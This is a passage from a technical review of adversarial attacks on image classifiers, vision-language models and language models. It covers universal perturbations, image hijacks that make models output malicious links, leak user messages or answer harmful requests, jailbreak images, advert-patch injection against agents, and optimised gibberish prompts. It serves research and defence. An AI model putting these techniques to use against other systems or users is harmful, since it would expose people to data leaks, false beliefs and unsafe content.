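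Ye and colleagues also compared activations layer by layer in VGG-19. In the early layers, the activations for the combined image resembled those for the photograph. In deeper layers they grew steadily more like those for the pattern, and this shift was complete before the final layers that assign the label. This is evidence that the perturbation changes the network's internal activity, though it doesn't identify which concepts became active.

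### In what sense the perturbation is a feature

Zhang and colleagues use "feature" to mean something in the input that produces a strong, stable set of scores. They don't mean a direction in the activations, and the directions involved can't be identified from the output scores alone. Their claim also doesn't establish that a "sea lion" perturbation has much to do with sea lions, though the sea-lion-like shapes they noticed in it suggest that it might.

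Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, studied universal perturbations on networks that sort photographs into ten broad categories, such as birds, trucks and fungi. When magnified, the perturbations contained recognisable pieces of the target category, such as the outline of a bird's head. When the researchers tested random patches separately, those that looked most like the target were the most effective. The perturbations kept some of their effect when shifted, as a picture of a bird would. Ordinary adversarial perturbations, each made for one photograph, looked meaningless, and their effect fell to chance level after a shift of more than eight pixels.

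Despite this, universal perturbations appear to contain less of the information that distinguishes one category from another than ordinary adversarial perturbations do. Park and colleagues tested this with a training set in which only the perturbations were informative about the labels. They gave each photograph a random new label and added a perturbation towards that label, so a photograph of a truck might have a "bird" perturbation and the label "bird". They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It classified 74.5% of them correctly after training with ordinary adversarial perturbations and 23.2% after training with universal ones, compared with 10% for guessing.

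The perturbations lost the information well before they showed recognisable shapes. Accuracy fell to 34% when each perturbation had to work on 16 photographs instead of one, but the shapes became obvious only at around 64 or more. A plausible reason is that a perturbation made for one photograph can combine many faint cues that suit it, including statistical patterns that people don't notice, whereas one that has to work on every photograph must rely on the few cues strong enough to work on all of them.

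In another test, the researchers amplified a universal "bird" perturbation, and an ordinary network labelled more and more photographs as birds. A network with adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist attacks by training it on attacked images, was unaffected at every strength they tried, so whatever people see in the pattern was not enough to mislead it.

"Perturbations are features" therefore fairly describes how one particular network responds, since the pattern has a stable effect whatever photograph it is added to. The phrase is misleading if it suggests that the pattern contains a compact version of the concept, because another network can learn little from it. Consistent with this, the "sea lion" label failed to transfer, and Park and colleagues found that universal perturbations carried their target label to other networks less often than ordinary perturbations did.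 For an attacker, a pattern's resemblance to a sea lion is a poor guide to whether it will work on other networks.

### Classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Attacks with white-box access have become stronger. In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) slightly adjust the network's weights and the sample images during the search, always to make correct classification easier, so the perturbation has to work on a range of harder cases. With the same limit of 10 on pixel changes, their method changed between 93% and 98% of labels on five networks, with an average of 96%, compared with 82% for the 2016 algorithm. All five are older convolutional networks, so the result is better evidence of progress in attacks than of how current classifiers would fare. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) uses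 an evolutionary search, which researchers have seldom applied to universal perturbations.

Defences can make universal perturbations less effective, but they do not stop them entirely. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained VGG-F on images that carried universal perturbations, after which a newly computed perturbation changed 76% of labels, down from 94%. After a second round of retraining, the figure was 80%. Blocking known perturbations is unlikely to be enough, because their algorithm produces a different one when it processes the sample images in a different order. Weng and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks resisted universal perturbations better than ordinary ones. Cleaning the image before classification can also help. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested a method that adds noise and then removes it with an image-generating model, which reduced the average fooling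 rate to 40%. Weaker attacks had a fooling rate of 38% against the same defence, so the cleaning itself may cause some of the label changes.

The largest change since 2020 has been in targeted transfer, where a perturbation made using one model causes other models to output a chosen label. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) made a universal perturbation using only the public model CLIP and photographs from outside the attacked classifiers' categories. They optimised the perturbation to move each photograph's CLIP embedding in the direction from the text embedding of its own label to that of the target label. They chose "hen" as the target and tested the perturbation on 23 ImageNet classifiers that they had not used to make it. Average success rates for different families of networks ranged from 41% for Swin transformers to 85% for MobileNets. The best of three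 earlier attack methods, also run using CLIP, averaged 28%.

The comparison with the "sea lion" result is only approximate. On ImageNet, the only target was "hen", and many of the other classes are also birds. On a simpler set of ten categories, however, five further targets each averaged at least 90% success. The perturbation could also change pixel values by up to 32, more than three times the earlier limit. Halving the limit from 32 to 16 on the simpler set reduced success from 96% to 71%. Xu and colleagues report that with a limit of 16 the attack still worked on models that answer in text and on commercial image-search services, where it succeeded up to 84% of the time.

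Ten people with expertise in such attacks also inspected altered images. With a limit of 16, they rated nearly all the images as normal and saw no perturbation in 64.5%. With a limit of 32, the perturbation was mostly visible, but they still rated only about a third of the images as abnormal.

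## Adversarial images against models that read pictures and write text

Against an image classifier, noise can only change the label. A vision-language model reads a picture together with a written message and replies in free text, so an attacker can try to make it include a malicious link, state a false claim, or answer a request it would normally refuse. Optimised images have done all of these on models whose weights the attacker held, but rarely on any other model. When an attacker can reach a model only through an interface, as with recent commercial models, noise can often still make it describe a different picture from the one it was given.

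Most of these models join an image encoder, often CLIP or a similar one, to a language model. The encoder turns the picture into vectors, a small connecting network converts them into the form the language model uses for tokens, and the language model processes the picture and the message as one sequence. An attacker with the weights can therefore compute gradients from the words of the reply back to the pixels. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) describes attacks through images as "orders of magnitude simpler" to create than attacks through text. Its attack started from random pixels and optimised them to make the model begin its reply with chosen harmful text.

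### Optimising an image against the model itself

Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, looked for images that would control a model's reply whatever the user asked. They searched for the image $x$ that minimises

$$\sum_{c \in C} -\log P\big(B(c) \mid x, c\big)$$

Here $C$ is a large collection of user messages, $B(c)$ is the reply the attacker wants the model to give to message $c$, and $P$ is the probability that the model gives that reply. Because the sum runs over many messages, the image's effect can't depend on any particular one.

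They tried four attacks on LLaVA, an open model with 13 billion parameters, and defined success differently for each:

- Exact text: the reply had to match, character for character, a sentence inviting the user to download something from a malicious site.
- Leaked message: the reply had to be a correctly formed command to email the user's message to the attacker.
- Harmful request: the reply had to make a reasonable effort to do what the user asked, as judged by hand.
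- False belief: the answers to 20 questions had to fit the claim that the Eiffel Tower now stands in Rome, again as judged by hand.

The table shows the success rate, in per cent, for each limit on how far any pixel value (0 to 255) could change.

| Limit | Exact text | Leaked message | Harmful request | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 64 | 85 |
| 32 | 100 | 96 | 90 | 40 |
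| 16 | 99 | 90 | 92 | 10 |
| 8 | 99 | 73 | 92 | 5 |
| 4 | 94 | 80 | 76 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Original image | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The abstract gives a success rate of over 80% for all four attacks, but the false-belief attack reaches that rate only without a limit. For comparison, a string of optimised tokens added to the user's message produced the exact text 13.5% of the time and never leaked the message.

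To instil the false belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, Bailey and colleagues gave the model the claim as a written instruction, recorded the probabilities it then assigned to every possible next token, and optimised an image to reproduce them. Training on the replies alone would have had little effect, because most replies, such as the answer to a question about the capital of the United States, are the same with or without the claim. The best image also changed answers to questions that depended on the claim. When asked which river runs beside the Eiffel Tower, the model named the Tiber.

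Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, focused on harmful requests. They optimised one image per model to make the model begin every reply with "Sure, here it is" or, in a second version, with any of several agreeable phrases. An attack counted as successful if Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, rated the reply unsafe without seeing the question. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies on SafeBench, a set of harmful requests. For the last column, they optimised the image on the other three models, using several phrases.

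| Model | No attack | One phrase | Several phrases | Made on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 1.9 | 20.5 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 2.9 | 48.3 | 65.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 3.4 | 48.3 | 72.9 | 2.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 18.5 | 43.2 | 87.3 | 32.2 |

The choice of judge affects measured success rates. When Rahmatullaev and colleagues scored SafeBench's own attacks on Phi with Llama Guard, 16% were judged successful. Under SafeBench's procedure, in which several models deliberate, fewer than 4% were.

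### How often the attacker's content appears

Liu and Lao (2026) argue in *VisInject* that many reported success rates mix disruption with targeted injection, and they measure the two separately. In their scenario, a user uploads a photo and asks an innocent question about it. The attacker controls only the pixels and picks one of seven target phrases, including a web address, a request for a card number and a false claim about an election.

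The attack has two stages. The first uses the method of Rahmatullaev and colleagues to optimise an image that pushes two, three or four open models towards the phrase. The result doesn't look like a photo, so a user would be unlikely to upload it. The second stage therefore passes it through AnyAttack, a public pair of networks. A CLIP encoder summarises the image as 768 numbers, and the other network turns these into noise that can be added to any photo without changing any pixel value by more than 16.

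Liu and Lao added such noise to seven pictures, using seven target phrases and sets of two, three and four models. They asked every model in the set used to make the noise 15 questions about each picture. This gave 6,615 pairs of replies, each with one reply to the clean picture and one to the altered picture. They counted a pair as disrupted if a text-matching program rated the two replies less than 0.85 similar, where 1 means identical, and 66.4% of pairs were disrupted. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro then judged whether the altered picture had introduced any of the target into the reply.

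| Content in the reply | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The target phrase, word for word or nearly | 2 | 0.030% |
| Something of the same kind, such as "account number" for "card number" | 17 | 0.257% |
| A fragment of the theme, such as a mention of advertisements | 31 | 0.469% |
| Any of these | 50 | 0.756% |

Disruption was therefore almost 90 times as common as even the loosest form of injection.

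The 66.4% average combines very different results across the four models. The noise disrupted none of the 2,205 pairs from BLIP-2, which made up exactly a third of the total, but it disrupted over 99% of the pairs from the other three models. Many of these changes were only in wording, but by the judge's stricter standard, the noise changed the substance of about 70% of the three models' replies. Some target content appeared in 1.1%.

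BLIP-2 also explains why disruption rose from 50.0% with two models in the search to 66.2% with three and 74.7% with four. Liu and Lao interpret the rise as a benefit of the larger sets, but BLIP-2 was in every set, so its share of the pairs fell from a half to a third to a quarter. If the noise always disrupted the other models and never BLIP-2, the rates would be 50%, 66.7% and 75%.

Liu and Lao suggest several reasons for BLIP-2's immunity. AnyAttack's noise may not suit it, the test shrank each picture before BLIP-2 received it, and BLIP-2 compresses the picture into 32 vectors, which could discard the noise. Compression alone is unlikely to protect a model, because InstructBLIP, a closely related model that compresses pictures similarly, produced Bailey and colleagues' exact text 80.6% of the time when they included that model in their search. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language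 Models* (Fang, Fang and Wang, 2026) also reports a successful attack on BLIP-2, though that attack alters the text input as well. A count of exactly zero might also come from a fault in the test, for instance if BLIP-2 gave much the same short reply to any picture.

### How far to trust the VisInject figures

No one has checked the judge against human labels. The comparison labels came from another AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, although the paper attributes them to "a human labeller". The two models agreed well on 110 examples (a kappa of 0.77, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), so they apply similar standards, but a person might apply different ones.

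Liu and Lao also report no comparison with random noise of the same size. Some of the disruption might have occurred with any noise, since even a small change to a picture can make a model word its description differently. Some of the 31 thematic fragments might also have appeared with any noise. A model that mistakes a photo of a cat for a collage of text has to invent some text, and with seven target themes to match, a word such as "PRESIDENT" could be a coincidence.

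Even the two exact hits are open to doubt. Both came from one model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and one picture, a screenshot of Python code. The altered screenshot made the model describe a web browser and include the target address. That address is the standard placeholder in technical documentation, so it is a likely output for any model that misidentifies an image as a browser. Counting how often the address appeared when the noise had a different target could test this.

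The paper also reports that injections cluster on screenshots and documents, which is true of the clearest cases but not of all 50. Its percentages for each picture work out to 29 injections on the four screenshots and documents, or about 7.3 each, and 21 on the three ordinary photos, or 7 each. A scanned bill had 13, and a screenshot of a chat had none.

### Why the success rates differ so much

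At the same limit of 16, Bailey and colleagues got their exact text 99% of the time, while Liu and Lao got theirs 0.03% of the time. The results are compatible because the two attacks make their images differently. An image hijack comes from searching directly on the victim model, so every pixel is chosen to produce the target sentence. In VisInject, the search optimises an intermediate image that is never shown to the victim, and only the information kept in a 768-number summary of that image can affect the photo.

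The summary probably loses the sentence. AnyAttack is designed to make a model treat one picture as another, so its noise should push the victim model to respond as if shown the intermediate image, which most models would describe as an abstract jumble. This would explain why replies often mention collages and fragments of text, but it is an inference, since Liu and Lao don't report how well the intermediate images worked when shown to the models directly.

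AnyAttack also loses detail when used as intended. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used it to try to make the commercial model GPT-6 Astra describe one picture as another. The description resembled the target picture in 28% of cases but included all of the target's keywords in only 5%. Part of this weakness must come from attacking a model that was not used to make the noise.

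The rates of Rahmatullaev and colleagues also differ because stopping a model from refusing is easier than making it write an exact sentence. An attack that only has to stop a refusal can succeed with any of thousands of unsafe replies to a harmful request.

Each setting corresponds to a different attacker. Image hijacks correspond to someone attacking a product built on a published model, who can run the search on an identical copy. A user trying to get past the refusals of a model on their own computer has the same access and doesn't need to disguise the image. VisInject more closely matches someone who spreads altered photos and hopes that others will upload them, because making noise for each new photo takes almost no computation. But its tests were easier than that attacker's task, since the search had already used every model tested. Someone attacking a commercial assistant would have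 to rely on the image transferring from other models.

### Hijacks and jailbreaks seldom transfer

Liu and Lao tested an outside model only once, by uploading the successful code screenshot to GPT-4o. GPT-4o mentioned distortion, read the code correctly and didn't produce the address. They kept no transcript, and a single upload is very little evidence, but larger studies have had similar results.

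Bailey and colleagues optimised images on LLaVA to produce the exact target text and tested them on BLIP-2, then did the reverse. No image worked in either direction. An image optimised on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together succeeded 99.8% of the time on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but never on BLIP-2. It did lower BLIP-2's loss on the target from about 5 to between 3 and 4. If that loss is an average per token, the typical probability of each correct token rose from below 1% to between 2% and 5%, which is still far too low to produce a whole sentence. The last column of the Rahmatullaev table shows a similar failure for harmful requests. Three of the four models gave about as many unsafe replies as without an attack. Only LLaVA, which already had the weakest safeguards, gave noticeably more.

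*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, by Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), is the largest test, covering more than 40 open models. The researchers optimised images to make models answer harmful requests, and another model, Claude 3 Opus, scored how harmful and how useful the answers were. Every image worked on the model it was optimised for but on no other, even when two models shared an image encoder or a language model. Images optimised on eight models at once worked on all eight but on no other models.

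Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for conditions under which images would transfer. When four models started out identical and differed only in some extra training data, an image made on one raised the others' scores from about 15% to 40–60%, compared with 87.5% on the original. Further training weakened the effect. An image made for a model after one pass through its data scored about 40% on the same model after three passes, compared with about 30% for an unoptimised image. The only strong transfer came from optimising an image on eight close variants of the target, which few attackers of a commercial model would have. The researchers stress that they aren't claiming transferable attacks don't exist.

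### Making a commercial model see a different picture

Adversarial images transfer much better between models when the attacker only wants to change what the model recognises in the picture. Zhao and colleagues start with an ordinary photo and a target picture. They optimise noise using several open image encoders, and no language model, so that the altered photo's embedding moves towards the target's.

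Earlier attacks of this kind used a different random crop at each step, and Zhao and colleagues found that the gradients from two overlapping crops had almost nothing in common. The encoders divide an image along a fixed grid, so shifting a crop by a few pixels changes the contents of every patch. If the gradient from one crop is $\mu + \xi$, where $\mu$ is shared by all crops and $\xi$ is particular to that crop, then averaging over $K$ crops leaves $\mu$ intact and, if the $\xi$ terms are uncorrelated, divides their variance by $K$. Noise optimised with the averaged gradient depends less on the position of any one encoder's grid, which should also help it work on encoders the attacker has never seen.

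*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) adds a way to choose where to put the noise. They cover parts of the photo, ask an open model to describe what remains, and concentrate the noise on the regions that most affect its answers. The table shows both studies' results on commercial models, in per cent, for attacks that never queried the target model. Each study used 100 pairs of pictures and a limit of 16.

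| Study | Model | Description resembles the target | All target keywords present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 60 | 20 |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-6.1 Sol | 61 | 16 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97 | 48 |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | GPT-5 | 93 | 19 |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | Gemini-3.5-Flash | 81 | 16 |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 10 |

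The first column of results uses a lenient standard. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy counted a success when a language model rated the similarity of two descriptions at 0.3 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlike Liu and Lao, they checked the model's judgements against people, who agreed with it on 93.7% of 300 samples. The keyword column shows that the noise usually conveys the general subject of the target picture but loses some details.

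Newer models aren't consistently harder to fool. M-Attack, the method that Zhao and colleagues improved on, succeeded 96% of the time on GPT-5 in one study and 40% on GPT-6 Astra in the other. Its success rate on Claude, however, rose from 9% on Sonnet 4.6 to 85% on Sonnet 5.5. The studies used different judges, so these comparisons are rough, but differences this large are unlikely to come from the judges alone. Reasoning doesn't reliably help either. OpenAI's o3, which can reason about images, sometimes detected suspicious marks in the pictures used by Zhao and colleagues, but its final answers still followed the target 98% of the time. A tighter limit on changes to the picture protects models better. With a limit of 4, every attack tested was weak on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

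These attacks inject a chosen concept into models whose weights the attacker has never seen. Neither study tested whether noise could make the same models write a chosen sentence or comply with a harmful request. Bailey and colleagues distinguish such attacks, which change the data in an image, from their own, which hide instructions in it. Concept attacks probably transfer better than jailbreaks because image encoders trained on similar photos learn similar representations of a dog, so noise that several encoders represent as a dog will probably have the same effect on another. Training doesn't teach models to respond to any particular meaningless pattern with "Sure", so they have no shared response for a jailbreak to exploit. This explanation fits Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that a shared image encoder didn't help jailbreaks transfer.

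### Adverts and screenshots

Some models work as agents, reading web pages or screenshots and acting on a user's behalf. An attacker may control only part of what such a model sees, for example one advert. Bailey and colleagues simulated this by confining the noise to a square patch of the picture. A patch covering 7% of the pixels made LLaVA produce the attacker's exact text 95% of the time, but made it leak the user's message only 4% of the time. A patch covering about 20% made it leak the message 92% of the time.

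These figures assume that the attacker knows exactly where the patch will appear. When the position varied, making LLaVA write the exact text took a patch covering about half the picture, and a patch of that size never made it leak the message. On a real page, an advert's position in the screenshot depends on the window size and how far the user has scrolled, so the test with varying positions is probably more realistic. LLaVA had no email tool in these experiments, so it only wrote a command that a connected tool could have carried out.

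In *LAMP*, Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026) consider a page with several pictures, some of which the attacker controls. They optimise universal noise on a public model to draw its attention away from the clean pictures and the text, so that a few altered pictures can affect how the model reads all of them. The attacker doesn't need to know how many pictures the page contains or their order. The attack aims only to disrupt the model, because the search only lowers the probability of the correct answer.

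## Gibberish text that language models read as meaningful

An attacker can make noise in a photograph hard to see by spreading it thinly, but every token in a text prompt is visible. Optimised text therefore tends to look like gibberish, mixing word fragments, stray punctuation and several languages. Some of it makes a model reply as it would to a particular readable prompt, or write a sentence the researchers chose in advance. Much of this gibberish has some meaning, because it contains ordinary words related to the output.

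Most of these experiments use Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a version of the gradient-guided token search described earlier, which needs white-box access.

### Evil twins

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for gibberish that gets the same replies as a natural prompt. If $p^*$ is the natural prompt and $p$ the gibberish, they measured the difference between the replies with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

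$$d_{KL}(p^* \| p) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\big[\log P(d \mid p^*) - \log P(d \mid p)\big]$$

Here $d$ is a reply, $P(d \mid p)$ is the probability that the model produces $d$ in response to prompt $p$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over replies to $p^*$. The divergence is zero only if each reply is equally likely under both prompts.

Suppose a model can only answer "yes" or "no", and $p^*$ produces "yes" 80% of the time. A candidate that produces "yes" 50% of the time has a divergence of 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. A candidate that produces "yes" only 1% of the time has a divergence of 0.8 ln(0.8/0.01) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.99), or about 3.2. The divergence is largest when a candidate almost never produces an output that the original prompt often produces.

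A prompt has too many possible replies to list, so Melamed and colleagues sampled 100 replies to each natural prompt and searched for the $p$ that made those replies most probable. For comparison, they showed GPT-4 the same replies and asked it to guess the prompt. The table gives three of their examples, with the natural words that remain in the gibberish.

| Natural prompt | GPT-4's guess | Divergence of guess | Divergence of gibberish | Surviving words |
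|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the star formation process. | What leads to the creation of new stars? | 16.3 | 4.4 | "of stars" |
| Name two ways to aerate soil. | How can I aerate soil in my garden? | 19.4 | 3.7 | "aerate soil" |
| Create a data model for a driver on a car-sharing platform | (a request for an example of such a data model) | 15.9 | 1.6 | "data model for a driver on a" |

A divergence of 4.4 means that a typical reply is about 80 times less probable under one prompt than under the other, and 16.3 means about 12 million times. These ratios build up over the whole reply. In a 100-token reply, each token would be on average about 4% or 15% less probable. The measure reflects the length and format of replies as well as their subject. GPT-4's question about soil drops the request for exactly two ways, which may be one reason its divergence is so high.

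The surviving words partly result from where the search began. The gibberish matched the original better than GPT-4's guess did in 92% of comparisons when the search started from that guess, but in only 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens.

The twins also worked on other models. Melamed and colleagues gave several models 100 twins optimised on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and had GPT-4 rate how well each reply answered the natural prompt. Vicuna-7B itself earned the top rating for 71 of them, Gemini Pro for 75, GPT-4 for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36. The twins transferred far better than the image hijacks that Bailey and colleagues tested, probably because any capable model can guess what someone wants from "aerate soil", whatever text surrounds it.

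### Making a model write a chosen sentence

An evil twin only has to produce similar replies. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) tried a harder task, using 20 tokens of gibberish to make a chat model write a specific sentence. They used 800 target texts from four sources and counted a success when the reply contained the exact target. The table shows the success rates in per cent.

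| Model | Wikipedia sentences | News headlines | Work emails | Harmful statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66 | 40 | 35 | 81 |
| Vicuna-13B | 71 | 44 | 35 | 77 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 40 | 29 | 20 | 55 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 30 | 13 | 13 | 42 |

Short targets were much easier to elicit. The success rate for targets of up to ten tokens was 91% on Vicuna-7B and 71% on LLaMA-2-7B, but for targets longer than 22 tokens it fell below 20% and 10%, respectively. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that gibberish mainly influences the first few tokens of a reply, after which the model continues from what it has already written.

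Their results are narrower than the claim in their introduction that such prompts can produce "any" target response. When the target was a random string of tokens, fewer than 3% of attempts succeeded. Across the four sources of target text, success was higher where the models found the texts more predictable. This may explain why harmful statements were the easiest targets, even though both families of models had been trained to avoid them. (The next section covers suffixes that defeat refusals.) Similarly, a LLaMA-2-7B that researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books still wrote target facts about them 36% of the time, compared with 66% for the original model.

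Some failures came close to the target text. One target described an album called *Moskva* by the Russian pop group Glukoza. The gibberish prompt included "Russian", "Studio" and the fragment "Mosk", and it made Vicuna-7B describe an album called *Moskva* by a different Russian band.

On average, the prompts shared only about two of their 20 tokens with the target, and sharing more didn't make success significantly more likely. Other tokens were related to the target less directly. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki", which never appeared in the targets, and prompts for headlines sometimes contained "news" or "title". Such words could steer a model toward that kind of text.

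Gibberish sometimes worked better than a plain request. When prompted with gibberish, LLaMA-2-7B gave each token of a Wikipedia target a typical probability of about 55%, compared with 15% when instructed to repeat the sentence. This comparison may overstate the gibberish's advantage, because a chat model following the instruction might first write something like "Sure, here it is", which lowers the probability that its response opens with the sentence itself. On both Vicuna models, the plain request worked better for most kinds of target.

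The prompts were also fragile. Removing or replacing a single token disabled more than 70% of the successful ones, and changing two or more disabled over 90%. Stripping the punctuation from the LLaMA-2 prompts disabled 97%. These figures count only exact reproduction, so a damaged prompt may still have conveyed the subject, as the one about *Moskva* did. But a small edit would usually stop an attacker who needs an exact web address or command.

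### How much shuffled words convey

In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could use information written in gibberish. They shuffled the words of a natural passage, inserted special characters, and optimised the result so that the models Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B could translate it back into the original. They then gave the gibberish to various models with an ordinary question about the passage.

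One set of questions was about invented facts, such as a made-up company's new product, which no model could have learned in training. The other consisted of 100 simple arithmetic problems. The table gives the average accuracy of five models that were not used in the search, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B.

| Questions | Natural text | Shuffled text | Optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
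| Arithmetic | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

The search starts from the shuffled text, so accuracy on that text shows how much the models could answer before any optimisation. Shuffling lowered the models' accuracy on invented facts by 0.44, and optimisation recovered 0.26 of that, or about 60%, so the search accounts for only part of the 0.80 accuracy. On arithmetic, optimisation recovered about 44% of the loss.

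Shuffled text works as well as it does because it keeps the keywords. If a passage mentions only one company, a question about which company launched a product has only one possible answer, whatever the word order. Arithmetic problems depend more on how the words relate. In one problem, Carly collected seven starfish with five arms each and one seastar with 14 arms, for a total of 49 arms. Once the words are shuffled, they could also mean that each starfish has 14 arms and the seastar has five, for a total of 103.

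The optimised version of this problem still contains all three numbers and the words "starfish", "seastar" and "arms". Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their strings inevitably keep tokens from the original. The results were much worse when they excluded those tokens and started the search without them. The strings are therefore better described as noisy versions of the original text than as noise that happens to have a meaning.

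Optimisation did work better than simply deleting tokens, however. Duan and colleagues also tried keeping only the 70% of tokens that most influenced the model, in their original order. Four models had accuracies between 0.12 and 0.25 on the arithmetic problems shortened this way, compared with 0.41 to 0.75 on the optimised text. The comparison is partly unfair, because deleting tokens can remove information needed to solve the problem. In the starfish example, the shortened version had lost the number 14, so neither a model nor a person could solve it.

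Stronger evidence comes from training. Duan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-70B on about 1,000 instructions, each paired with a good answer, and tested it on ordinary questions. The model scored 0.760 after training on the natural instructions and 0.748 after training on gibberish versions of them. It scored 0.627 with random tokens instead and 0.631 with no instructions at all. The gibberish must have conveyed much of the instructions' meaning, or it would have helped no more than random tokens did.

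Duan and colleagues also argue that models recover the correct order of the keywords while processing the question. They found that a model's activations for the gibberish and the natural passage became more alike during this step. This is weak evidence, because both inputs end with the same question, which would make the activations more alike anyway.

### Which tokens carry the meaning

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, took optimised prompts apart token by token. They used 208 prompts of ten tokens, each of which made the language model Pythia-6.9B produce one exact continuation, and found tokens with four different roles:

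- The last token usually had a natural connection to the first word of the continuation. Almost any replacement ruined the result.
- Prunable tokens, about a fifth of the total, did nothing. Rakotonirina and colleagues think that they were there only because the search had to fill ten places.
- Keywords had few substitutes, mostly with related meanings. "Irish" could replace "Ireland", for instance.
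- Filler tokens had many unrelated substitutes, but deleting them changed the continuation.

The influence of the last token makes sense in a model that writes one token at a time, since the continuation has to follow directly from it. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the prompts never occurred in Pythia's training text, but the pair formed by the prompt's last token and the first token of the continuation was about as common as pairs in ordinary writing.

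Keywords in otherwise gibberish prompts sometimes contributed their meaning much as they would in a sentence. One prompt containing "Phoenix" produced a continuation about the largest city in Arizona. When the researchers replaced "Phoenix" with "Toronto", the continuation ended in "Canada" instead. This tendency was modest, as among swaps that changed a single word of the continuation, the replacement token was closer in meaning to the new word in 59% of cases.

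The existence of filler tokens is consistent with the fragility that Cherepanova and Zou found. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried 10,000 common tokens in each position, and about three-quarters of the original tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. The average number of such substitutes was 303, but the median was only 15. Even 303 is only 3% of the tokens tried, so a randomly chosen replacement would usually change the continuation.

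This also helps to explain a result from Melamed and colleagues, who replaced tokens one at a time with a marker for an unknown word. They expected many of the strange tokens to make no difference, but the replacements generally changed the replies to evil twins more than the replies to natural prompts. They used only that one substitute, and replacing a filler token with the marker might change the reply even if hundreds of other substitutes would not.

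The order of the tokens in these prompts also matters. Shuffling all the tokens except the last reduced the average overlap with the original continuation to 0.06, where 1 means identical. Some of this drop may come from separating fragments that together form a word.

Natural prompts behaved similarly in several of these tests. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete an average of 61% of the tokens from ordinary sentences without changing what Pythia wrote next, often leaving near-gibberish. The last token was again the most important. Optimised gibberish may therefore work largely through the same shortcuts the model uses on normal text. All of these tests required an exact continuation and used models with up to 12 billion parameters, so larger models could differ.

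### Made-up words in image generators

Researchers have also discovered effective, apparently nonsensical prompts without using gradients or weights. The best-known case involves DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator that often put garbled writing in its pictures. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, asked it for a picture of two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, and then used the subtitles as new prompts. One word produced pictures of vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced pictures of birds. They proposed that the model had a hidden vocabulary and that the farmers were discussing birds that interfered with their crops.

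Daras and Dimakis themselves reported that some of the garbled text produced unrelated images, and that reliable examples took a lot of experimentation to find. A phrase that supposedly meant "bugs" produced images of bugs or pests only about half the time.

Critics thought the pattern might be mostly chance. *Image-generating AI could be creating its own strange 'secret language,' research suggests* (Sankaran, 2022) reported objections from Benjamin Hilton, an analyst at the non-profit 80,000 Hours. When Hilton added "3d render" to the phrase for bugs, he got sea-related pictures, whereas a word in a real vocabulary should keep its meaning when the style changes. He agreed that the bird phrase was consistent and strange. Daras replied with another garbled word, taken from a picture of men discussing football, that gave sports images about four times in ten. That figure is hard to interpret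 without knowing how often other garbled words give sports images, or images on any other theme that an observer might have accepted as a match.

Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, offered a simpler explanation: the bird phrase may work because it looks like a misspelt Latin name. DALL-E 2's text encoder splits unfamiliar words into fragments, and the first word of the phrase contains the opening fragments of both Apodidae and Ploceidae, the scientific names of two bird families.

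Millière then built words on this principle, without any search. He joined pieces of the German, Italian, French and Spanish words for the same thing into strings that looked like nonsense but reliably produced images of birds, butterflies or rabbits. Some also worked on DALL-E mini, a separate model that divides words differently, although one butterfly word produced mushrooms there. Made-up names that resembled German place names produced images of typical German or Austrian villages.

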